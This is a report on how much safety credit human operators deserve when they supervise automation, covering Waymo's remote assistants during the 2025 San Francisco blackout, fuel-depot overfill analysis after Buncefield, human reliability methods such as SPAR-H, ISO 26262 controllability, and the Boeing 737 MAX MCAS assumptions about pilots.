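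More notice of a takeover is not always safer in automated cars. Liang and colleagues report the concern that if a car requests a takeover before the driver can see any reason for it, the driver may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it.

Klein and Feltmate describe a 1960s experiment in which participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. The experimenters varied how often this happened, from 2% of the rows to 36%. When larger disks were more common, participants were more willing to respond. They reported more of the larger disks and also made more false reports. This is only indirect evidence about warnings, because the participants were themselves looking for larger disks and not answering alarms. It does not show how quickly an operator loses confidence in a warning. A company that relies on warnings should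 record how often its operators respond to them, and whether that changes over the months.

### Experience and training

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Companies often point to their operators' experience, which these findings suggest is not a sufficient safeguard. Experts were also prone to automation bias, which leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem it has not flagged. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias. Teams can show it too, so putting a second person in the car or control room may help less than a company expects.

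Practice improves some skills. At a 1961 symposium on vigilance, one participant reported that people who repeated a task on a second day detected more targets and made fewer false reports. Since both misses and false reports fell, these people had become better at telling targets from non-targets, not just more willing to respond. A reviewer can reasonably accept that training helps operators recognise a hazard they are looking at, but has much less reason to accept that it helps them keep watching for one.

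None of these studies compares experienced and new test drivers at judging whether a self-driving car is about to make a dangerous mistake. Years of ordinary driving should help an operator read traffic, but the operator must also predict what the software will do, and the next update may make that knowledge obsolete. If a company wants credit for its drivers' experience, it should show that they miss fewer dangers than new drivers do without making many more needless stops.

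### One person supervising many machines

Remote staff usually serve more than one vehicle. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 in February 2026, or roughly one assistant for every 43 vehicles. This can work if cars rarely need help and do not all need it at once.

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to congestion.

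In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said the surge began at about 5 p.m., some hours after the first signals failed. It suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says ordinary congestion and other causes account for some of the stops, so the total does not show how many cars were waiting for an assistant.

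*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge in requests had slowed both its remote assistants, who are the first source of help for a stuck car, and the hotline, which is the backup.

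Such a backlog can build up quickly. In an invented example, ten assistants who take 30 seconds over each request can clear 20 a minute. On an ordinary evening, 10 requests a minute arrive, and the assistants are idle half the time. Then the power fails and 40 a minute arrive. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting, and a car that asks for help then will wait ten minutes. If requests then fell back to 10 a minute, the assistants would still need 20 minutes to clear the queue.

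Even if all ten assistants in this example are alert, skilled and correct every time, too many requests can arrive together for them to answer promptly. A reviewer who tested the assistants one by one would miss this problem. The time required has to include the wait for a free assistant, and the company should calculate that wait for an event that affects the whole fleet. The assistants could keep up by spending only 15 seconds on each request, but that would halve the time they have to study each scene.

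Real traffic can make the queue worse. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Staff may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if they handle every car as a separate case.

A company can respond by adding staff or by reducing the number of requests. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued for adding staff in a Cyprus Mail report, saying the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. According to its filing, Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often, and an internal alert notifies staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

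In the invented example, the queue would never form if three-quarters of the cars could go without sending a request to an assistant. But that change would also remove a human check when the streets are least predictable. Before accepting it, a reviewer should check how often assistants had answered such requests by telling a car to wait. If they almost never did, the check added delay but little safety.

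### What frameworks for oversight require

Several research groups have tried to list what an operator needs to be effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an influential list of four conditions by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers must have the means to intervene, and enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it. They must be in control of themselves, which rules out someone who is drunk or exhausted, and they must want to do the job properly.

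Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight depends on the surrounding organisation, which has to assign the task, train the overseers, divide responsibilities and allow enough time. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. The first is for a person to take over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. The second is for the person to detect the machine's errors. The third is for the person and the machine together to do better than either alone, which means the operator must also avoid overriding correct decisions.

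Taken together, these frameworks ask for authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and an action that works. Researchers have tested these to very different degrees:

- **Awareness** has the most evidence behind it, from the experiments on vigilance and complacency. They mostly show how it fails.
- **A workable action** has good evidence for car takeovers, where researchers have measured how much time drivers need. There is much less for remote staff who share a queue.
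- **Skill** has some support, since practice can improve detection. Whether it improves judgement about autonomous vehicles is largely open.
- **Willingness** has had little direct testing. Mackworth found that urging people to concentrate did not help, but his volunteers had no employer who might punish them for stopping a machine, as Tesla's drivers reportedly feared.
- **Authority** is something experimenters normally grant to every participant, so their results cannot show what happens when an operator lacks it.

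Faas and colleagues explored willingness in four workshops, where participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The workshops illustrate how a task can discourage a willing person, although they were small and gathered opinions instead of measuring errors.

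Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. They warn that a badly designed role can create an illusion of control by making a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Before any trial, a reviewer can check for this problem by examining what the operator can see, what the controls do and whether the company lets its operators use them.

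## Putting a number on the operator's reliability

An operator who has enough time and is paying attention will still fail on some occasions, and a reviewer who gives credit for the operator needs some idea of how often. Refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots have a well-established way of using such estimates, called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). An engineer estimates how often a triggering fault occurs and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails:

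accident frequency = trigger frequency × failure probability of safeguard 1 × failure probability of safeguard 2 × …

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard, human or technical, fails on an occasion that calls for it.

Suppose a fuel tank fills past its normal level once every ten years. An alarm sounds, and an operator should close a valve. If the operator fails, an automatic shut-off with its own sensor should stop the flow, and it fails once in 100 demands. The estimated accident frequency depends on how often the engineer assumes the operator will fail.

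| Assumption about the operator | Calculation (per year) | Accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Fails one time in ten | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | One in 10,000 years |
| Fails half the time | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 | One in 2,000 years |
| Earns no credit | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | One in 1,000 years |

The last row applies if the alarm takes its reading from the gauge whose failure was the trigger. When that gauge sticks, the tank keeps filling and the alarm stays silent, so even an excellent operator has no alarm to respond to.

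If a stuck gauge causes only half of the overfills, the engineer can calculate the two halves separately, giving the operator no credit for the overfills caused by the gauge and the usual credit for the rest. The total is 0.00055 accidents a year, or about one in 1,800 years.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. The accident cost about £1 billion. According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013), a level sensor had failed, so its alarm never alerted the operator. A separate safety switch then failed to sound a second alarm or stop the flow.

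### The usual credit and its conditions

After Buncefield, British regulators and the fuel industry worked together on guidance for such calculations. That guidance, the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), lets a company claim a failure probability no lower than 0.1 for an operator's response to an ordinary alarm. The figure must cover the sensor, the alarm, the operator, and the valve or pump the operator uses. To claim a lower figure, a company must meet the formal standard for safety systems and assess how reliably the operator observes, diagnoses, plans and acts. Even then, the group holds that no safeguard that includes an operator can qualify for the standard's second level, which starts at one failure in 100 demands.

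Equipment failures count towards the 0.1 allowed for the whole chain. In example calculations, *Using Alarms* put the hardware's contribution at 0.045 for an ordinary control system and 0.024 for equipment built to the safety standard. With the ordinary system, the operator could fail in only about 6% of cases before the chain exceeded 0.1.

The leadership group attaches conditions to the credit. An operator must always be present, and the alarm must have high priority and clearly indicate the hazard. Written instructions must give the correct response, and operators must practise it. The sensor and the operator's action must be independent of the trigger and of the other safeguards.

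Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), who work for a safety consultancy, give more specific tests in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*. They accept a failure probability of 0.1 on expert judgement alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act. The response must also have explicit instructions, need only one person, and give feedback that it is working. Otherwise, the company must calculate the failure probability or measure it in drills. They also want an audit, typically after the first year and then every five years.

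Their paper includes results from 98 drills at plants in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. Nobody failed, and average times for the different alarms ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30. But the card told the operator that there was an alarm, so the drills could not measure how often operators would miss one.

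Some alarms had only five drills each. Operators who fail one time in ten would pass five drills in a row 59% of the time, and operators who fail three times in ten would do so 17% of the time. It takes 29 straight successes to be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.1. All three companies believe they can pool the results for different alarms, which would give them enough drills. Pooling seems reasonable for similar, well-practised tasks, but less so when one alarm is much harder to interpret than the rest.

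Even a capable operator can fail if the alarm system is poor. If a company has not reviewed its alarms and shown that the system performs well, *Using Alarms* recommends assigning the operator a failure probability of at least 0.5, as in the second row of the tank example, and sometimes giving the operator no credit. One reason is that such a system may produce frequent false alarms.

### Why British reviewers objected to companies' claims

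Fuel companies submitted their analyses to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them for HSE. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) described the problems in a later round, after the leadership group had published its guidance.

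Many figures had no evidence behind them. In the first round, companies usually took the operator's figure of 0.1 from a table in the standard without explaining why it fitted their site. Some later claimed that operators would make a particular error only once in 1,000 attempts. HSE's human factors specialists considered this rate very low and in need of strong support from task analysis, training, regular audits and past performance. One engineer said that his company had always used its error figures and that he didn't know where they came from.

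Another company had one operator read a tank's gauge and a second check the level by dipping the tank. It gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get a joint error probability of one in a million. Chambers and Pearson objected that people who work together are likely to make related errors. The leadership group also warns that the first person may take less care if they know somebody will check. If the second operator missed the first one's mistake half the time, a joint error would happen once in 2,000 attempts, 500 times as often as the company claimed.

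Other studies broke the independence rule more directly. Some counted a gauge's failure as the trigger and then claimed credit for an alarm from the same gauge. Others described an "independent alarm" but left out who would respond or how that person would stop the flow. In one of the 15 earlier studies, the company multiplied its risk by 0.2 because its staff were trained. Chambers and colleagues suggested removing this factor because training is not a separate safeguard. Training is already one of the conditions for the ordinary credit.

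*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) lists three situations in which HSE would not accept credit for the operator: the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, has to use the same valve as another safeguard, or has other demands on their time. The third could count against a test driver who also types notes.

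An operator's error can also start the dangerous event. The leadership group gives the example of a weekly task with a 1% chance of a particular error, which produces about one error every two years. Bridges and colleagues would not credit the same operator with correcting that error, because its cause, such as fatigue or a bad instruction, may still be present.

### Calculating an error probability

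To produce a figure for a particular task, an analyst can use a human reliability method. One widely used example is SPAR-H, which Boring and Blackman of the Idaho National Laboratory describe as reliable and easy to use. Blackman was one of its developers. The method has five steps:

1. Decide whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis starts with an error probability of 0.01 and action with 0.001.
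2. Rate eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, controls and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier. Ordinary conditions have a multiplier of 1, bad conditions a higher one, and some good conditions a lower one.
3. Multiply the starting probability by all eight multipliers. If three or more factors are unfavourable, apply a correction that keeps the result below 1.
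4. Raise the result if the error is linked to an earlier one, for instance because the same crew has already misread the same display.
5. Check the result against a minimum, so that a run of favourable ratings cannot make the operator look almost perfect.

Suppose the operator at the fuel depot has barely enough time to work out which tank is overfilling, which has a multiplier of 10. Stress is high (2) and the problem is moderately complex (2), while the other factors are ordinary. The combined multiplier is 40, which would give a diagnosis error of 0.4. Because three factors are unfavourable, the analyst applies the correction:

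corrected probability = (0.01 × 40) ÷ (0.01 × 39 + 1) = 0.29

Closing the valve is simple, so only stress raises the probability of an action error, from 0.001 to 0.002. Adding the two error probabilities leaves the total at about 0.29. The operator would fail almost three times in ten, well short of the usual credit. The tank in the earlier example would then have an accident about once every 3,400 years.

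If a second analyst thinks the operator has adequate time, the time multiplier falls to 1, only two factors are unfavourable, and the total is 0.042. Disagreement over one rating has changed the total by a factor of seven, and the operator now passes the 0.1 test instead of failing it. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence behind each rating. For this one, the timed trials that the NRC requires could show whether the operator has adequate time.

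HEART, another common method, starts with the error rate for a general type of task and adjusts it for conditions that make mistakes more likely. Chambers and Pearson found that companies often chose the general rate and left out the adjustments, which made their operators look more reliable. HSE's own guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, warns that HEART needs an expert and is subject to user error.

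Bridges and colleagues have modified SPAR-H for process plants, and the multipliers in their version greatly affect the result. An operator who practises a response once a year, in otherwise ideal conditions, has a failure probability of about 0.022. Slight fatigue doubles this, and procedures that are at most 75% accurate multiply it by 20. Bridges and colleagues call both conditions normal for the industry. Together they give a failure probability of 0.88, so an operator at a normal plant would earn no credit. Either many companies claim far too much credit for their operators or these multipliers are too high. The successful drills suggest that they are too high for some plants, though a drill is less stressful than a real emergency.

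### Comparing predictions with real crews

Researchers have tested these methods by asking analysts to predict how crews would perform in a simulator. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) reports the largest of these tests of human reliability analysis (HRA), which involved organisations from ten countries. Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated nuclear emergencies at a laboratory in Halden, Norway, and analysts made their predictions without knowing the results. The methods included HEART and SPAR-H, which two teams applied separately.

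According to the NRC, the comparison covered nine actions after a steam generator tube rupture and four after a loss of feedwater. Dang, Massaiu and colleagues explain in *Quantitative results of the HRA empirical study* that the researchers compared the probabilities and also checked whether each method had correctly identified what would make an action difficult. A method can produce a plausible number for the wrong reasons, and a company that relied on it might then fix the wrong problem.

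The methods gave different probabilities for the same actions, so they could not all have been right. The final report lists weaknesses as well as strengths for every method, including both applications of SPAR-H. The study therefore gives a reviewer no reason to accept a figure just because a recognised method produced it.

The effect of a single factor also proved difficult to isolate, because one factor can compensate for another. For example, a very experienced crew may cope with a poor procedure, while a new crew may not. A method that gives each factor a fixed multiplier can't easily represent this. The NRC has since developed IDHEAS-ECA, a method that models failures of detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. It was still unclear how to combine the factors, and the agency paid PNNL, a US government laboratory, to evaluate the technical basis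 for the new method's approach.

Fourteen crews are enough to expose a badly wrong prediction about a difficult action. If a method predicts one failure in 100 and half the crews fail, the method is wrong. The test is much weaker for easy actions. If crews fail one time in ten, all 14 will still succeed about 23% of the time, so a perfect result cannot distinguish a failure probability of 0.1 from one of 0.001. Many safety claims depend on figures in that range.

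The study also covered only control room crews following emergency procedures at conventional reactors. Its results may well apply to other control rooms, but they are weak evidence about a test driver who has two seconds to react and no procedure to follow.

### Car parts that depend on a driver

Road vehicle safety assessments also use a form of operator credit, and a company that automates a car may rely on it without realising. ISO 26262 is the international standard for preventing harm from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and how easily people could avoid the harm. The last rating, called controllability, is where the operator gets credit. Together, the ratings determine how rigorously the company must develop the component, from level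 A up to level D. The least serious hazards need only ordinary quality management.

For a fault that could kill and that matters in everyday driving, the assumed driver response has a large effect.

| Controllability | Drivers who could usually avoid harm | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 99% or more | B |
| Normal | 90% to 99% | C |
| Difficult or impossible | Under 90% | D |

If almost any driver could cope, the company may develop the component to a standard two levels lower. This gives drivers more credit than the process industry gives operators, although the percentages describe how many drivers can cope, not how often one driver fails. The difference is partly justified, because a person who is already steering feels the car pull to one side and corrects it at once, while a control room operator has to notice an alarm and work out what it means.

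That justification no longer applies when nobody is driving. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes the problem. The safety argument for a conventional car that meets ISO 26262 assumes that a competent driver will deal with certain faults. A company that installs automated driving in such a car may cite its existing compliance, but the argument holds only if the automated system deals with those faults instead.

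Koopman and colleagues list things drivers do when a car fails. They press the brake pedal much harder if the power assistance stops working, keep control after a tyre bursts, and find a way to stop when debris has wrecked the windscreen. If the headlights go out at speed, they use whatever light remains to stop. An automated system may have no equivalent response, because its designers never thought of these as driving tasks.

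For example, the original manufacturer might have judged that nearly all drivers could press the brake pedal hard enough after a loss of power assistance, and so developed the part to level B. Without a driver, the hazard may be uncontrollable, which would require level D. The existing evidence for the same part would then be insufficient. The company could use a better part, or show that its own system can apply the brakes with enough force.

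The maker of the automated system may not know what the car's manufacturer assumed. Koopman and colleagues recommend obtaining those assumptions or reconstructing them. If that is impossible, the system's maker should analyse how each component could fail and check that the automated system would respond safely. It should also treat defects reported in comparable production cars as realistic possibilities, since they have already happened. Examples include unintended acceleration and a drivetrain that reports the wrong direction of travel.

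Engineers disagree about how far to adapt the standard. *Controllability and Driving Automation* argues that, without human intervention, a company must either treat the hazard as uncontrollable or depart from the standard. It suggests that redefining controllability could lead to more reasonable requirements. This proposal has some merit, because an automated system that reliably handles a fault reduces the risk. A reviewer should still ask for evidence that the system handles the fault reliably, and should check that the fault cannot also disable the system.

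A test driver restores only some of the original protection. The standard's driver is already in control of the car, whereas a test driver may have to notice the fault and take over before correcting it. The company may also be relying on the same person to catch software errors. If a power failure disables both the brake assistance and the automated driving, the driver faces two problems at once, and the safety case should not treat them as separate events with separate chances of success. A remote assistant, who cannot steer or brake, provides no controllability as the standard defines it.

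### How far to rely on the numbers

Numbers make a claim easier to check. The company with two operators at its tank wrote 0.001 × 0.001, so reviewers could see that it had treated the two people as independent. A statement that experienced staff confirm every reading would not have shown this. Numbers also let a reviewer compare an operator with an automatic valve and see which assumption most affects the result.

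Of the 15 studies that Chambers and colleagues examined, 11 recommended adding a certified safety system or replacing the existing alarm with one, typically one that closes the valve automatically. The reviewers thought this was a good position to take, given the problems they had found in the analyses.

Chambers and Pearson note, however, that an operator's reliability can change from hour to hour with fatigue, illness, stress or complacency, so a long-term average may be a poor guide to a particular night shift. Chambers adds that engineers who concentrate on estimating human error can overlook the more useful task of finding barriers against it.

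A more serious difficulty for autonomous systems is that LOPA needs a known trigger and a planned response. Bridges and colleagues exclude any alarm response that requires an operator to diagnose a new kind of fault. Yet companies often put a person in a self-driving car because they cannot predict everything the software will do. An unforeseen error has no trigger frequency to start from, probably no alarm, and no response the driver has practised. A company could still assign the driver a failure probability of 0.1, but would have none of the support the process industry requires for that figure.

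For these reasons, a reviewer would do better to treat 0.1 as a limit on credit than as a forecast, and to recalculate the result with less favourable values. Only one of the 15 British studies included such a sensitivity analysis. If the target for the tank were one accident in 5,000 years, the design would pass if the operator's probability of failure were 0.1 and fail if it were 0.5, so approval would depend entirely on the evidence about the operator. The company could gather that evidence, or improve the automatic shut-off so that it failed only once in 1,000 demands. The tank would then have one accident in 10,000 years with no credit for the operator.

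## Testing assumptions about operators with real crews

A company can gather evidence about its operators by recording what they do in a simulated emergency. Boeing did this for the 737 MAX airliner, but its simulated emergency was much easier to recognise than the real one. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand, the wing flaps were retracted, and a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). It then moved the stabilizer, the small wing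 at the tail, to bring the nose down.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later, so a faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) later reviewed the aircraft, it listed safety issues with the original design, including MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabilizer.

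To stop the pushes permanently, pilots had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor, and then adjust the stabilizer by hand. These steps were part of an existing emergency procedure for a "runaway stabilizer". Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem as a runaway and follow that procedure.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily notice an unintended stabilizer movement, counter it immediately with their normal controls, and carry out any emergency steps they had memorised. It also assumed that this would take no exceptional skill or strength. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

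Boeing's assumptions about crews determined how much protection MCAS needed. Manufacturers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines the safety requirements. Typically, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would lose control, it would have had to rate the failure as more severe and add much stronger safeguards. Carmakers make a similar assumption about drivers when they rate a fault as easy to control.

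Boeing checked the hazard rating in an engineering simulator. It made the stabilizer move as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier. Boeing wanted to see how they responded to the movement, whatever had caused it, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor. In 2016 it revised MCAS for low-speed flight and had pilots evaluate the hazard again in a motion simulator, but the rating did not change.

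The omission mattered because a faulty sensor triggers MCAS and also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit. It sets off the stick shaker too, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The simulator pilots faced one problem with clear symptoms and none of these distractions.

### What the crews faced

On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started during takeoff, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots countered it and later extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, though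 they only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several pushes they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used the cutout switches. When he turned the power back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. They flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabilizer by hand.

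After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the signs of a faulty sensor and instructed pilots to leave the stabilizer trim switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same kind of fault on March 10, 2019. They discussed the switches after MCAS pushed the nose down a second time, and apparently used them, but the stabilizer was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim adjustments about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that someone had turned the trim power back on. Five seconds later, MCAS acted again and the aircraft dived.

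### The dispute over the crew's performance

Ethiopian and American investigators disagree about how much the second crew contributed to the accident. The Ethiopian final report, published in December 2022, gave the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause and treated them as unrecoverable. In published comments, the NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by managing the event properly under the procedures of the time. It also argued that the Ethiopian investigators had not fully examined the crew's performance. One issue was speed, because the engines stayed near takeoff power and the stabilizer gets harder to move by hand as an aircraft flies faster.

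Both sides could be partly right. The NTSB had itself criticised Boeing's assumptions in 2019, so it evidently did not think a crew's mistakes excused a weak safety assessment. A certifier needs to know how often ordinary crews would recover. Whether these particular pilots acted reasonably is a separate question, and hindsight makes it harder to answer fairly.

Three crews met the fault in service and one landed safely. In the terms the NRC uses for reactor crews, this shows that recovery was feasible but not that it was reliable. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they cast serious doubt on the assumption that crews would respond promptly and correctly, especially since even the crew that landed did not respond as Boeing had expected.

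### The 2019 recommendations

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. Pilots have to divide their attention among the alerts, which may call for different checklists. The board saw a similarity with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had not helped that crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes.

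In September 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations. In a partly favourable assessment the following year, the NTSB's chairman wrote that changes to 737 MAX pilot procedures were "generally consistent with the intent" of one recommendation and that expanded safety assessments were "positive progress" on another, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FAA's Proposed Boeing 737 Max Fixes Win Key Endorsement of NTSB*.

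Congress went further in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act directs the FAA to write rules requiring any company that significantly changes an airliner to assess the change using realistic pilot response times. It also orders an expert review of the assumptions that the FAA and manufacturers make about pilots, and requires evaluations of new airliners to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience.

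One of the Act's strongest provisions has an uncertain starting date. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA may not certify a new or changed airliner unless the company has used realistic pilot response times based on test data, analysis or other technical methods. But this ban begins only the day after the FAA issues regulations that follow from the expert review. Because the Act also lets the FAA decide which of the review's recommendations need regulations, the agency has considerable control over when the ban takes effect.

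The FAA's guidance has changed gradually. Its main circular on human factors in the cockpit, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), predates both crashes and was still active in late 2025. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz reviewed research for the agency in *Human Factors Information and Processes* (2024) and found plenty of useful material, but no publication that its evaluators could adopt as guidance. The FAA has since produced some specialised tools, including Fercho and Watson's *Federal Aviation Administration Aircraft Evaluation Division Operations and Human Factors Evaluation Aid* (2026), which helps evaluators judge a single type of cockpit guidance system.

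The table lists relevant developments up to 2026. They are separate from the NTSB's own formal rating of each response.

| Recommendation to the FAA | Relevant developments |
|---|---|
| A-19-10: have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with all possible alerts, and improve its design, procedures or training where needed | Boeing revised MCAS and the FAA revised pilot procedures. The NTSB's favourable remark on procedures in 2020 appears to concern this item |
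| A-19-11: require the same of all other US-certified airliners | The 2020 Act calls for realistic response times when a company makes a significant design change, which leaves out older designs that stay the same |
| A-19-12: alert foreign regulators to the problem | The Act requires the FAA to notify them of the expert review's report, a related but separate step |
| A-19-13: develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots | Manufacturers published guidance from 2023 to 2025, and the FAA funded research and evaluation aids |
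| A-19-14: build those methods into regulations and guidance | The Act provides for new regulations, but the 2013 human factors circular was still active in late 2025 |
| A-19-15: set design standards for tools that help pilots to prioritise alerts | Cardosi and colleagues still listed the management of developing faults as a research gap in 2024 |
| A-19-16: require such tools on airliners | This step depends on the standards in A-19-15 |

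### How long pilots take to respond

*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body, traces a common assumption about pilots' response time to FAA guidance for test flights. That guidance has test pilots wait before correcting a fault, to allow at least one second for recognition and one to three seconds for reaction. A joint review by several aviation authorities found that manufacturers seemed to have turned these delays into a design assumption that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds.

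A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, but an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no fault. The joint review could not find any studies to support the FAA's figures for pilot response times. In some of the agency's own research, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance allows, even for events they expected.

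Cardosi and colleagues describe simulator studies from the early 1980s in which pilots received an alert that called for immediate action. The pilots took two or three seconds to detect the alert, five or six to decide what to do, and one or two to begin doing it. The researchers concluded that designers should allow eight to eleven seconds. On the accident flights, the first MCAS push lasted nine or ten seconds, so a pilot who needed eleven would not have begun to respond until after it ended.

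Preparation can shorten these times considerably. In an early study of collision warnings, pilots took between one and seven seconds to move the controls. In a later study, pilots responded in under two seconds on average, but they had received a preliminary warning 40 seconds earlier and met several of these alerts during the session. As with takeover requests in cars, a company should apply such a result only to a system that gives the same notice.

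### Measuring recognition separately from action

GAMA recommends that manufacturers develop a way to demonstrate realistic response times, including both recognition and reaction. Measuring the two separately helps identify the right remedy. Pilots who are slow to recognise a fault may need a clearer alert, while those who recognise it but then struggle may need a simpler procedure or a control that is easier to reach.

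The Lion Air accident shows why a single reaction time can mislead. The crew countered the first push, so a test that timed only the first corrective action would have recorded a success. But they kept countering each push without using the cutout switches that would have stopped them. A tester should therefore record when the crew first counter the symptom, when they show that they understand the fault (for instance, by naming it or choosing the right checklist), and when they complete the action that makes the aircraft safe.

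### Choosing representative pilots

The choice of pilots can weaken a test, as Boeing's choice of fault did. Cardosi and colleagues point out that experts process information differently from novices and use different problem-solving strategies, so professional test pilots are not the best guide to how airline pilots will behave.

Experience may matter a great deal in an emergency. In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) examined five accidents, including both 737 MAX crashes and the 2009 landing on the Hudson River. They found that experienced crews made well-reasoned and well-timed decisions, and that time pressure could make responses worse. They call their observations somewhat speculative, and five accidents are too few to separate the effect of experience from the many other differences between the flights. The finding about experience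 is still a good reason to include inexperienced pilots in a test.

GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) gives advice on which pilots to include. For certification tests, it suggests choosing airline and other operational pilots first, and test pilots who work on development last. Nobody who helped to design the system or write the scenarios should be a subject. GAMA recommends three to five crews, preferably five for novel or complex designs. Some pilots should have close to the minimum flying hours for the aircraft, and others more than 3,000. Both members of a crew should come from the same airline, so that differences between airlines' procedures do not confuse the results.

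Manufacturers wrote this guidance for manufacturers. Ratan Khatwa of Boeing chaired the working group, and Mark Nikolic of the aircraft company Joby led the task, with colleagues from Embraer, Garmin and Gulfstream. Airbus and Dassault contributed to the review. The contributors know how companies run such tests, but their employers pay for those tests. The guidance is voluntary and often recommends diversity only where it is "practical". A regulator should ask a company to justify each departure from the guidance.

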